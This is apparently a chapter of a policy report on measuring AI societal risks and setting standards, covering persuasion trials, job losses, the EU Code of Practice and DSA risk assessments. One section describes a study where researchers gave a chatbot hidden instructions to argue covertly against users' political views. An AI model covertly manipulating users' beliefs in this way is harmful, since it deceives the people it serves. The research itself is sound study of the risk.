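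Engineers in nuclear power and aerospace use probabilistic risk assessment for such calculations. They break a reactor into parts, estimate how often each part fails, and combine the rates. A neural network does not have parts with known failure rates, and its behaviour can change when a developer retrains it. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) therefore changes the method. Assessors work through a list of what the system can do, what it knows, what it has access to and which areas of life it could affect. They trace paths forward from the system to possible harms, and backward from harms to the system. They then assign each risk a likelihood band and a severity band, record their evidence and assumptions, and combine the results in a report card.

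When there is little history, bands reflect the uncertainty better than exact figures, but they can be very wide. If a harm has between a 1 in 1,000 and a 1 in 100 chance of happening each year, and would cause between $10 million and $100 million of damage, the expected loss is anywhere from $10,000 to $1 million a year. That range might be enough to rank the risk against others, but not to tell whether it meets a limit of $100,000 a year.

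Many estimates have to come from experts, because tests of AI models rarely measure what a risk model needs. Researchers can collect these estimates with established procedures, such as the Delphi method that the MIT-led survey used, but few people understand both AI and, say, the defences of a power grid. Skilled forecasters could replace some of the specialists, though nobody knows how well they would do on technical questions. Some researchers have asked language models to simulate experts. This is cheap, and the answers can be close to those of human experts, but it means relying on AI systems to estimate the dangers of AI.

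The hardest problem is checking whether a risk model is right. Insurers can compare a flood model with records of past floods, but there are no records of AI catastrophes. Jackson and colleagues suggest testing single steps of a risk model, for example by measuring how much an AI model helps novice hackers with a set task. They also suggest building several risk models on different assumptions. If one predicts $10 million of damage and another $50 million, but the same safeguard would help most in both, a company can still choose that safeguard with some confidence.

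Workshop participants also did not settle who should build and maintain the models, or how much of them to publish, since a detailed plan of an attack could help attackers. They generally thought that major changes, such as the release of a much more capable AI system, should prompt an update, but they did not agree on how often to update. The discussion covered cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but not job losses or bias. Those slower harms are probably at least as difficult to model, because no single event marks when they happen.

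### Measuring effects in the world

In a field experiment, researchers randomly give some people or offices an AI system and compare them with others without it. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) likens this to a drug trial, which starts small and expands as evidence of safety builds up. Random assignment is the best way to show that AI caused a change. It works less well when the effects spread from one group to the other, and a trial of a few months cannot measure a harm that takes ten years to develop.

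Monitoring after release can catch harms that nobody thought to test for. Developers can see how people use their products, and several databases collect reports of incidents. But Jackson and colleagues note that records of cyber vulnerabilities typically do not include whether AI was involved. As attackers adopt AI, attacks made without it will also become harder to find for comparison.

Neither method shows how several companies would fare in the same crisis, as a bank stress test does. In a stress test, the regulator describes an imaginary crisis, such as a deep recession with falling house prices, and the banks or the regulator's staff work out how much each bank would lose. Every bank faces the same crisis, so the regulator can see whether many would be in trouble at once.

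A similar exercise could measure the harm from shared hiring software. Suppose a regulator ran the same 1,000 invented applications through test copies of five supermarket chains' systems, each of which rejects 80% of applicants. All five would reject about 328 of the applications if the chains judged independently, and 800 if their systems were identical. A result of 600 would mean that the systems were rejecting many more of the same people than they would if the chains judged independently.

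A stress test covers only the crisis its designers imagine. The Franco-Belgian bank Dexia passed the European stress test in July 2011 and needed a government rescue that October. Companies could also prepare for a scenario they knew in advance, and competitors might refuse to take part unless the law required them to.

### A full example: political persuasion

Political persuasion is a good test case for what a standard could do, because researchers have studied it both in arranged conversations and in conditions close to everyday use.

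*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants. In three of them, people rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. A control group chatted about a non-political topic. AI raised agreement by about 13 points more than the control conversation did, compared with 8.3 points for elite debaters and 6.9 for professional canvassers. The debaters included four world champions and had about eight hours of paid preparation.

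The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a control conversation, AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence and professional canvassers by about 7 pence.

AI's advantage seems to come mainly from how much it can write. It produced 294 words per reply almost instantly, whereas the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited AI to a similar length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Among participants who answered a follow-up survey five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

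In those experiments, the researchers had arranged for every conversation to take place. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied people who mostly chose their own subjects. They built a chatbot, recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and let them use it for four weeks. They then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups:

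- For 1,422 people, hidden instructions told the chatbot to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. It was to do so briefly, at most once per conversation, and only when the subject came up naturally.
- Another 1,106 people used the ordinary chatbot.
- The other 632 also used the ordinary chatbot, but had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

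Eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points. The 1-point change can't be distinguished from zero (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7 points). On a more sensitive scale that combined three questions, the researchers found a small effect from the covert argument, about a tenth the size of the open conversation's.

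The effect was small partly because the chatbot rarely had a chance to argue. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had come across the subject. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news and suggested economic topics to discuss, but by the end 40% still had not come across it. The arguments were also short. The sentences that named basic income came to about 54 words in a typical covert conversation, compared with 212 in an open one. Even among people who received a covert argument, the estimated effect was less than a fifth of the open conversation's.

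The comparison favours the open conversation in one respect, because the researchers measured its effect straight away, whereas a person in the covert group might have read the last argument weeks before the survey. The covert effect was so small that Velez and colleagues cancelled a planned follow-up, so nobody knows how long either effect lasted.

A company that tried harder might persuade people more effectively, because the hidden instructions were restrained and the researchers did not train the model to be persuasive. But it might also lose customers, because people in the covert group were slightly more likely to think the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it.

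### One risk, several sizes

Both studies are careful, yet together they could support almost any view of the risk.

| What the researchers measured | Effect of AI |
|---|---|
| Support for a basic income, straight after one open conversation | 21 points |
| Support for a basic income, after eight weeks of covert argument | 1 point, which could be zero |
| Agreement with UK policies, straight after one open conversation | 12.9 points |
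| Agreement with the same policies, five to ten months later | 1.9 points |
| Donation from a £1 bonus, straight after one open conversation | 21 pence more |
| A new donation decision, about four and a half months later | None detected |

Even the "points" measure different things. The basic income figures count people who changed sides, while the UK figures are average movements on a 100-point scale, where many people could move from 55 to 65 without changing sides.

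OpenAI dropped persuasion from its tracked risks in 2025, and Google DeepMind added manipulation to its own. Either company could cite figures here to support its decision.

The number of people affected can reverse the comparison again. Suppose 10 million voters in a referendum use the same chatbot. If 0.5% of them have an open conversation with a persuasive AI, a 21-point shift moves 10,500 votes. If the company covertly instructs the chatbot to argue with all 10 million, a 1-point shift moves 100,000 votes, almost ten times as many despite the smaller effect per person.

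This calculation is very uncertain, because the experiment's results are consistent with anything from 160,000 votes in the wrong direction to 370,000 in the right one. The chatbot also argued against each person's existing view, whereas a real campaign would push everyone the same way. Views on a heated issue would probably be harder to change than views on basic income. To detect a real 1-point effect four times out of five, the trial would have needed about 37,000 people, more than 14 times as many as answered its final survey.

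A measurement standard would stop a company from choosing whichever figure suited it. It would have to settle at least these questions:

| What to fix | A possible rule | What changes without it |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Recruit ordinary users of the product, including people who never discuss politics with it | A test of willing debaters overstates how many people the arguments reach |
| Duration | Run the trial for at least eight weeks, and survey people again six months later | An effect of 12.9 points can shrink to 1.9 |
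| Comparison group | Compare with the same chatbot without persuasive instructions, and report any comparison with humans separately | AI's effect is about 13 points against a neutral chat but 4.6 against elite debaters |
| Outcome | Choose one attitude scale and one yes-or-no question in advance | The same trial can find a small effect or none |
| Exposure | Report how many people met a persuasive message, and how often | Readers cannot tell a weak argument from a rare one |
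| Sensitivity | State the smallest effect that the trial could reliably detect | A small trial can make a real effect look like none |

The rule on outcomes matters because Velez and colleagues decided how to turn their scale into a yes-or-no vote only after the trial, as they acknowledge. They also recommend measuring exposure, which a test that gives everybody a political conversation does not do. According to Anthropic figures they cite, only about 0.5% of US conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026 concerned elections or voting.

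Both experiments used AI that had been instructed to persuade people. A trial to find out whether an ordinary chatbot influences its users without such instructions would need a comparison group that used a different chatbot or none at all. Regulators could also have an independent team ask popular chatbots the same political questions every week, and investigate any sudden change in the answers. This would cost much less than such a trial, and could catch covert instructions without measuring their effect.

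### A harder case: employment

Employment is much easier to measure than opinion because governments have counted jobs for decades. In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US reported that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have had if the pre-pandemic trend had continued. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. According to Axios, the report found that the gap came from reduced hiring rather than layoffs. It pointed to AI as a possible cause.

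It could not go much further, because there is no United States without AI to compare with. The size of the gap depends on how many jobs there would have been without AI. Suppose a country had 50 million office jobs in 2019 and has 52 million seven years later. If office jobs had been growing by 1% a year, the trend predicts 53.6 million, which leaves a shortfall of 1.6 million. If the right figure is 0.5%, the trend predicts 51.8 million, and there is a small surplus. Even if the shortfall is real, high interest rates or excessive hiring just after the pandemic could explain part of it.

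A randomised trial would not fully solve this problem. If one of two rival firms with 100 employees each adopts AI, it might win customers from the other and grow to 110 employees while its rival shrinks to 85. Comparing the two would suggest that AI added 25 jobs, although together they lost five. The trial would therefore be misleading about the labour market, even though it accurately measured what happens to a firm that adopts AI.

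Researchers can better judge whether AI caused changes in employment by comparing occupations that AI affects a great deal with those it hardly affects, or regions where firms adopted it at different times. To do this, they need to know who adopted AI, when, and for which tasks. A process standard could require large employers to record these facts, along with their hiring, in the same format. The standard would not measure how many jobs AI had destroyed, but researchers are unlikely to find out without such records.

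### What could have a standard now

A measurement standard is realistic when people agree on what to count and can make a fair comparison. A process standard requires less, because assessors can follow it even if they cannot produce a reliable figure at the end. On that basis, the main societal risks divide roughly as follows:

| Risk | Standard that is realistic now | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion in conversations with AI | Measurement | Researchers can assign people at random and measure the change |
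| The same applicants losing out at many employers | Measurement, if employers have to take part | Identical test applications give a simple count |
| Energy use and emissions | Measurement, if developers disclose the data | The quantities are physical |
| Groups of agents mismanaging shared resources | Process | Results depend heavily on a set-up that nobody has agreed on |
| Several developers' systems failing together | Process | Assessors can share a scenario but have little history for estimating its likelihood |
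| Lost jobs | Process | The totals are reliable but the cause is not |
| Effects of AI on election results | Process | Trials measure opinions, and many other things influence a vote |
| Loss of mental skills | Neither | There is no settled definition, and the harm could take years to appear |
| Loss of a shared sense of reality | Neither | People do not agree on what would count as evidence |
| Centralisation of power | Neither | Market shares are easy to count, but they are only one form of power |

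These are judgements, and a measurement standard would cover only part of each risk. For example, a standard trial could measure how much a chatbot changes people's opinions in eight weeks, but not its effect on political debate over ten years.

A process standard for the last three risks would probably achieve little at present. A company that had to assess whether it was becoming too powerful could choose a definition that gave a reassuring answer, because there is no agreed one. Independent research on definitions would be more useful. Loss of mental skills may be the first of the three to become measurable, because psychologists already have good tests of memory and reasoning. Schools or offices could introduce AI at different times, chosen at random, and compare how well people work without it.

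## How can standards bodies get these risks assessed?

Standards bodies can best get a risk assessed by naming it on a list that companies must work through. The main evidence for this is the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary document with a safety chapter for the most advanced models. The chapter names four risks that signatories must always assess and leaves them to identify any others. The compliance frameworks that OpenAI and Anthropic have since publicly described cover only those four. The people who write such lists therefore strongly influence which harms companies study.

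### How a voluntary document creates pressure

The supermarket's supplier is not legally required to follow a standard, but it may have good reasons to. One is that following a harmonised standard gives it a presumption of compliance, so it does not have to persuade the regulator that its own method is good enough.

Customers can also push suppliers towards a standard. A supermarket might consider only suppliers with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, because checking a certificate takes a few minutes, while checking a risk assessment could take weeks. A supplier that lost two large contracts this way would probably apply for a certificate. Anthropic has one and presents it as independent validation of how it manages risk.

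The supermarket could make a standard binding by writing it into its contract with the supplier. If the supplier promised to run the paired-CV test before every update and then didn't, the supermarket could sue for breach without having to prove that the supplier was careless.

Courts can treat a standard as evidence of what a careful company does, but following one is not a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper*, an American case from 1932, two tugs lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court held the owner liable because a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. A company could similarly lose a case over an obvious risk that its industry's standard left out.

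These pressures can change whether an assessment is worth doing. In the earlier example, a developer would spend $2 million on an assessment that saved it only $1 million. Suppose a standard comes with a ready-made test that cuts the cost to $1.5 million, and a certificate brings in $800,000 of extra profit. The developer would now spend $1.5 million to gain $1.8 million, so it does the assessment. But if the standard leaves the risk out, the assessment still costs $2 million and saves $1 million.

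The code has a weaker legal status than a harmonised standard, though writers often describe them the same way. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal paper, says that companies that follow the code receive a presumption of conformity. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* says so too, and argues that the same incentive led companies to adopt earlier EU codes. However, the official text, the European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), warns that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Under the AI Act, companies can use the code to demonstrate compliance only until a harmonised standard replaces it.

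The difference may matter little in practice. The EU's AI Office, which enforces the rules on general-purpose models, sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office expects companies either to have signed the code or to comply with its three chapters in another way. A company that refuses to sign will therefore probably have to compare its own approach with the code's.

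### Two routes to an assessment

Independent experts appointed by the Commission wrote the safety chapter in nine months, with comments from companies, civil society groups and researchers. In a statement accompanying *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the text, they said they had expected it to apply to only 5 to 15 companies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists 27 organisations that had signed the code by December 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Many of the others are small firms that probably have no model advanced enough for the safety chapter to apply.

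Signatories must always assess these four risks, which the code calls "specified systemic risks":

| Specified risk | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Making such attacks or accidents much easier to cause, or much more harmful |
| Loss of control | People losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model |
| Cyber offence | Enabling large, sophisticated cyberattacks, for example on critical infrastructure |
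| Harmful manipulation | Strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions |

For anything else, the signatory first lists the risks that its model might create. It must consider risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It must also draw on examples in the code's appendix, which include discrimination, loss of privacy, environmental damage, threats to democratic processes and the concentration of power. It then analyses each risk and decides which are systemic.

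A systemic risk has three essential characteristics. It is specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. It has a significant impact on the EU market. This impact can spread at scale across the value chain, from the model to the products built on it and the people who use them. The code also lists features that are not essential but strengthen the case for treating a risk as systemic, such as harm that happens quickly, reaches many people or is hard to reverse.

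Once a signatory identifies a risk as systemic, it must describe how the harm could happen, test the model, estimate the probability and severity of the harm, and keep monitoring after release. It must also set acceptance criteria and not release the model unless the risk is acceptable. For the four specified risks, these criteria must include measurable levels of capability, at least one of which the model has not yet reached. If the signatory decides that a risk is not systemic, it has none of these duties for that risk.

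### Is the concentration of power a systemic risk?

Suppose one developer's AI agents could do most of Europe's office work within three years. The developer could then decide which businesses got the best agents and at what price. A government using the agents could also do without many of the officials who might refuse an unlawful order. An assessor at the company would have to check these scenarios against the three essential characteristics.

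| Characteristic | Reason to think the risk has it | Reason to think it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Specific to high-impact capabilities | Only the most advanced models can do enough skilled work to replace so many people | Chips, data and existing customers also give companies power, and a weaker model inside popular software might have a similar effect |
| Significant impact on the EU market | Businesses across Europe could depend on one company's prices and terms | The power might be political, with little direct effect on the market |
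| Spreads at scale across the value chain | A change to the model would affect every product that uses it | A company that keeps its best model for itself passes nothing along the chain |

An honest assessor could reach either answer, because the risk passes if they imagine a company selling agents to every business in Europe but could fail if they imagine a company or government using them in secret. Requiring all three characteristics also makes exclusion more likely. If assessors judged each characteristic to be present 70% of the time, and these judgements were independent, they would find all three only about 34% of the time.

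The assessor's employer could also lose sales if the assessor says yes. The code partly guards against this by requiring signatories to record the key decisions in their assessments and show them to the AI Office on request, so the office could find out why a company had excluded the risk. However, signatories have to publish summaries of their frameworks and reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, so outsiders may never see the reasons.

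### The 2025 dispute over fundamental rights

In March 2025, the third draft of the code put risks to fundamental rights on a list for "potential consideration", along with child sexual abuse material and intimate images made or shared without consent. Sixteen organisations and individuals, including the Ada Lovelace Institute, objected in a letter to the Commission, published as the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Civil society's urgent warning*. They noted that politicians who had negotiated the AI Act had also written to the Commission to object.

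The letter and a longer analysis, the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), set out the drafters' reasons and replied to them:

| Reason for the optional list | Critics' reply |
|---|---|
| The AI Act links systemic risk to high-impact capabilities, and risks to rights don't always come from these | The Act's definition names fundamental rights, and a widely used model can do great harm even if its capabilities are not new |
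| Other laws deal better with these risks | Those laws cover different companies or only some uses of AI |
| The harm depends more on the product than on the model | A company that builds a product often can't correct a fault in the model underneath |
| Companies can comply more easily if the code resembles the safety frameworks they already have | All but one of those frameworks neglect human rights and child abuse, so the code would repeat their gaps |

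The drafters had a reasonable legal argument, because the Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to high-impact capabilities. The risk that a model marks down people with employment gaps might not qualify, since a much weaker model could do the same. But the argument does not exclude every risk to rights, because some harms can grow with capability. The Center for Democracy & Technology cited research showing that larger models understood African American English better but could also be more prejudiced against its speakers.

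The argument about other laws is weaker. The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The AI Act's fundamental rights impact assessments apply to public authorities and some private companies. Suppose a model gives worse advice to people who write in a certain dialect, and a company uses it in a chatbot for tenants. If the chatbot does not count as high-risk under the Act, the company may have no duty to assess this problem, and it could not retrain the model in any case.

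The critics also warned that a company could choose a narrow list of risks, pay for an excellent independent assessment and receive a good result even though nobody had looked at discrimination. The third draft did not require outside assessors to examine any risks beyond those the company had selected.

The final text, which the Commission published in July 2025, was a compromise. Companies can no longer ignore risks to fundamental rights when they compile their lists, but these risks still have to pass the test of three essential characteristics. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) observes that the four specified risks refer to fundamental rights only to a limited extent, under harmful manipulation. Outside assessment is also still limited, because signatories must give independent evaluators free access to their models only for the systemic risks that the signatories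 themselves have identified.

### What signatories now assess

OpenAI and Anthropic each have their own safety policy and a separate framework for complying with the law. Comparing the two documents shows which risks each company chose for itself and which it added for regulators. OpenAI's own policy is the Preparedness Framework described earlier. It published its compliance framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on 28 May 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework dates from December 2025.

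| Risk | Must signatories always assess it? | Thresholds in the company's own policy | In the compliance framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Yes | Both companies | Both |
| Cyber offence | Yes | OpenAI only | Both |
| Loss of control | Yes | Anthropic; OpenAI in part, through AI that improves AI | Both |
| Harmful manipulation | Yes | Neither | Both |
| Discrimination on a large scale | No | Neither | Neither |
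| Concentration of power | No | Neither | Neither |

Manipulation is the most informative row. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in April 2025, three months before the final EU code made manipulation a specified risk. It now covers manipulation again, but only in its compliance framework. Both companies' frameworks also serve a Californian law on catastrophic risks. That law does not list manipulation, so the EU code is the more likely reason OpenAI covers it again.

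Naming manipulation as a risk has not yet led to much assessment of it. OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm for the other three risks, but describes its approach to manipulation as "exploratory" and sets out no capability levels for it. It argues that monitoring after release often deals with influence operations better than testing a model beforehand. An AI safety researcher had made a similar argument to Fortune in 2025, while Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called OpenAI's decision to downgrade the risk a mistake. The code still requires measurable levels for manipulation. OpenAI's document is a public summary, and the full version it must send to the AI Office may contain them.

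A better standard could set out a trial, like the persuasion experiments described earlier, for developers to run before a major release. This would give them a way to carry out the duty that the code has already created.

A company can work through a broad list of risks and still leave out slow harms, as OpenAI's definition of systemic risk shows. The definition covers severe harm, "including" more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of losses from a single incident. Suppose a bias in a popular model cost 500,000 Europeans $4,000 each in lost wages over a year. The losses would total $2 billion, but not from a single incident. OpenAI could still assess this harm because the definition says "including", but the harm would not fit the company's main example.

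Anthropic studies some risks missing from its framework. It reports work on discrimination, child safety and elections, and has published six studies of how people use AI in the economy. These studies may be more useful than a rushed section in a compliance document, though they have no acceptance criteria.

The code's list of four risks also influences organisations that never signed it. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) sorts existing safety tests under the same four headings to rate models for the public. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) compares the code's rules on identifying risks with the policies of eight companies, including three from China. These comparisons can reveal gaps, but a dashboard limited to the four risks will not prompt readers to look for others.

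METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for companies that want to follow the code, always includes the four specified risks. A company adds others only if they meet criteria based on the code's three characteristics. The August 2025 version gave concentration of power as an example of a risk to review, but the November version dropped the examples and kept only the five broad types. METR does not present the template as its own recommendation, but a busy compliance team could still fill in the four ready-made sections without adding any other risks.

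This evidence covers two companies and comes mostly from summaries, so other signatories may have gone further. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that a minority of company frameworks cover large-scale discrimination or child sexual exploitation. Companies can therefore include such risks in their frameworks, but most have chosen not to.

### Improving the list

Putting every societal risk on the mandatory list would not get them all assessed, because some risks still have no agreed definition and the code covers only risks "stemming from the model", which leaves out harms that build up across developers.

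It would be cheaper to require companies to publish their reasons whenever they decide that one of the code's examples is not a systemic risk. A company would then have to explain why it excluded the concentration of power, for example, and economists or rivals could challenge the explanation. Companies could still give weak reasons, but readers would at least know that a company had considered the risk and decided it was not systemic.

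The code's drafters recommended reviewing it regularly, for example every two years, which would put the first review in 2027. They also wanted emergency updates in rare cases. A review could add a risk to the mandatory list once researchers had developed a usable test for it. It could also remove a risk if assessments repeatedly found little danger, which would leave companies more time to assess the others.

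### How standards committees work

The code is temporary. If the EU adopts a harmonised standard for the most advanced models, the committee that writes it could keep the four risks, add to them or remove some. The code's drafters also hope their chapter will be a starting point for global standards, so it matters who sits on both the European and global committees.

ISO and the IEC consist of national standards bodies, such as the British Standards Institution. A joint committee of the two organisations writes their AI standards. An expert usually joins through a national committee, which agrees on its country's position and sends delegates to the international one. The delegates discuss successive drafts, and each country then has one vote. A final draft passes if at least two-thirds of the participating countries that vote approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.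 The process often takes about three years.

The European committee, JTC 21, belongs to the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC and has worked on AI since 2021. National delegations and experts write the drafts, which then go out for public comment and a vote weighted by the size of each country. JTC 21 can adopt an international standard instead of writing its own. This is difficult for risk management because the AI Act protects people's health, safety and rights, while the main ISO standards are about risks to an organisation's objectives. The committee has therefore been writing a separate European standard.

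In 2023 the Commission asked for standards on ten subjects, including risk management, data quality and human oversight, for high-risk AI systems such as software that sorts job applications. The request did not cover general-purpose models. The committees missed the original deadline of April 2025, and the first draft, on quality management, did not go out for public comment until that October. The same month, to speed up the work, CEN and CENELEC decided to let small groups finish the most delayed drafts and to let some standards skip the final vote. The EU has since postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI inside products that other safety laws cover, as 高 (2026) reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*.

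Shortcuts can get standards finished sooner, but they give outsiders fewer chances to object. A company with full-time standards staff can join a small drafting group more easily than a charity whose only AI expert has other work to do.

### Who can afford to take part

Some national bodies charge fees, but the largest cost is usually the expert's time. An expert who spent six hours a week on calls and drafts for 46 weeks a year, plus two full-time weeks at meetings, would work 356 hours a year. At €60 an hour, with €3,000 for travel, participation would cost about €24,000 a year, or €73,000 over three years. An organisation that wanted to follow several drafts at once would need more people.

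A large company can easily justify sending an expert to help write a standard. If a strict standard would force it to spend €5 million on changing its processes, even a 2% chance of preventing the change is worth €100,000. A charity for job seekers that sends an expert gets no money back, however much its work helps the public. Writing a standard therefore has the same incentive problem as assessing a societal risk.

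The membership of JTC 21 fits this pattern. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in January 2025 that 55% of the committee's 143 members came from companies or consultancies. This does not prove that these members wrote weak standards. Companies know how their systems work, and a committee without them could easily write rules that nobody could follow. But engineers may have little experience of deciding what counts as indirect discrimination or when an interference with privacy is proportionate.

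*The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2024) argues that people harmed by algorithms are rarely represented in standards work. Those people can't vote out the members of a standards committee, and they may have to pay to read the standards, because standards bodies sell many of their documents. In 2024 the EU's highest court ruled that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that the public has an overriding interest in access to them.

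Standards bodies reply that their process is already open. Anyone with an interest can apply to join a national committee or comment on a draft, and the committees try to reach consensus rather than outvote a minority. They also argue that elected lawmakers set the goals, while standards only describe how to meet them. The EU funds organisations that represent consumers, workers, environmental interests and small businesses in standards work. The Center for Democracy & Technology pointed out that the AI Act allows the Commission to write its own rules if a harmonised standard does too little for fundamental rights.

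These safeguards help, but they are limited. Public comments arrive after a committee has made most of its choices, and the EU-funded organisations can take part but can't vote on the final text. None of the four funded categories is specifically for people who face discrimination. The line between goals and technical details is also unclear. A lawmaker might require "appropriate" accuracy for all groups, but the committee makes a political choice when it decides whether a difference of two or eight percentage points is appropriate.

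### New boards and funded seats

Manheim and colleagues propose an AI audit standards board, a permanent body that would keep revising the methods auditors use, and compare it to the boards that set accounting rules. They argue that fixed standards can do harm because AI changes so fast. In less than a year, ChatGPT gained a new underlying model and the ability to interpret and create images. The board would cover a company's development process and safety culture as well as its finished models. People who benefit from AI and people harmed by it would both help decide what to audit.

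A permanent board could add a risk to the list faster than a committee that takes three years. But its membership could be just as unequal, and companies would have more reason to influence it if it had more power. Manheim and colleagues acknowledge this danger, citing the influence that drug companies have gained over their regulators. A board would need conflict-of-interest rules and its own funding to be independent in practice.

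Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024), in *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, make a narrower proposal. A group of independent researchers within the EU's existing institutions would write and update standards for testing general-purpose models. It would aim for four qualities:

- internal validity, so that a result is correct for the conditions of the test
- external validity, so that it also predicts behaviour outside the test
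- reproducibility, so that others get the same result from the same materials
- portability, so that other organisations can easily run the test on their own equipment

The final code requires the first three of these but does not mention portability. The taskforce could therefore add most by making tests easy to share, which would help small evaluators and regulators check a company's results. This work would improve tests for risks already on the list, but even an excellent test for biological weapons does not help anyone assess the concentration of power. The taskforce would also need a mandate to recommend adding new risks to the list.

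Paskov and colleagues suggest placing the taskforce under either the EU's scientific panel or its Advisory Forum, which advises the Commission and in which CEN has a permanent seat. The Forum now has a formal place for critics of the code. In November 2026 it elected one co-chair for commercial members and another for non-commercial members, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The non-commercial co-chair is Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology's European office. The Forum can set up groups to study particular questions, so it could examine the code's list of risks without a change in the law, but the Commission would not have to follow its advice.

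The simplest change is to pay for civil society seats on existing committees. Funding 20 experts for three years would cost about €1.5 million, or €73,000 per expert for the whole period. The experts could achieve more if they joined while a committee was deciding which risks to cover, because later comments mostly concern wording. Someone independent of the companies would also have to choose which groups get seats and rotate them, since a consumer organisation and an anti-racism charity may want different things.

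Giving civil society groups seats on a committee would not guarantee that it listened to them. Such groups took part in drafting the code from early on, and after they protested, the final text required companies to at least consider risks to fundamental rights. But the groups did not get those risks onto the mandatory list. To do that, they would probably have needed votes as well as seats, or a Commission willing to reject the draft.

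## What happens when the law requires an assessment?

Laws can get companies to write risk assessments, but the record so far suggests that few companies look hard for harm in their own products unless a regulator tests the results. Three sets of rules have been in force long enough to judge: the EU's Digital Services Act, a New York City law on hiring software, and a Canadian directive for government agencies. Each let the organisations it covered decide something important, such as what to measure or whether the rules applied to them. The newer laws on advanced AI do much the same.

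### The yearly cycle for large platforms

The Digital Services Act puts its strictest duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 34, each must assess its systemic risks every year, and again before it launches a feature likely to have a critical effect on them. It has to cover four groups of risks:

- the spread of illegal content
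- harm to fundamental rights
- harm to elections, public debate and public security
- harm to public health, children and people's wellbeing, and gender-based violence

*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* points out that the Act lists these risks instead of giving a single definition of systemic risk. A platform therefore can't leave risks to elections out of its assessment by arguing that they don't fit a definition, as a company can with many risks under the EU's code for advanced AI models.

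The platform must consider how its recommender system (the software that chooses what each user sees), moderation, rules, advertising and use of data affect each risk. Article 35 requires it to reduce the risks it finds. Under Article 37, it pays an outside auditor to check every year whether it has met its duties. The auditor's opinion on each duty can be positive, positive with comments or negative. Unless the opinion is fully positive, the auditor also recommends changes. The platform then publishes its assessment, the audit and its response to the recommendations, with confidential details removed. The European Commission can investigate a company and fine it up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

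These duties will soon apply to ChatGPT, which the Commission designated as a very large search engine on 31 August 2026, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*. The Commission designated two other services the same day, bringing the total to 28, and all three must comply by January 2027. OpenAI will then have to assess ChatGPT's effects on elections and wellbeing, neither of which its own Preparedness Framework tracks. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, expect many questions about the designation to remain open until the Commission begins supervising the company.

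### How platforms assessed themselves

The Act specifies which risks to assess but not how to assess them. *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026) reviewed the reports of eight social media platforms and found that only Facebook and Instagram, both owned by Meta, took the same approach.

The differences are clearest in how platforms sample their content. Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues (2025), in *Doing Audits Right?*, thought Snapchat's approach was the best. The company checked a random sample every day and stated a margin of error. YouTube estimated the share of videos that broke its rules, using "statistically significant samples", but did not give their size. Meta mentioned only "continuous testing". The researchers could not identify the sampling method for ten of the 15 services or groups of services they listed.

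Without these details, readers cannot compare two platforms' figures. Suppose 2% of uploaded videos break the rules, and a platform's filters remove three-quarters of those. The rate would be 2% in a sample taken before filtering, which covers what people try to post, and about 0.5% in one taken afterwards, which covers what users might see. A platform could report either figure as the amount of harmful content.

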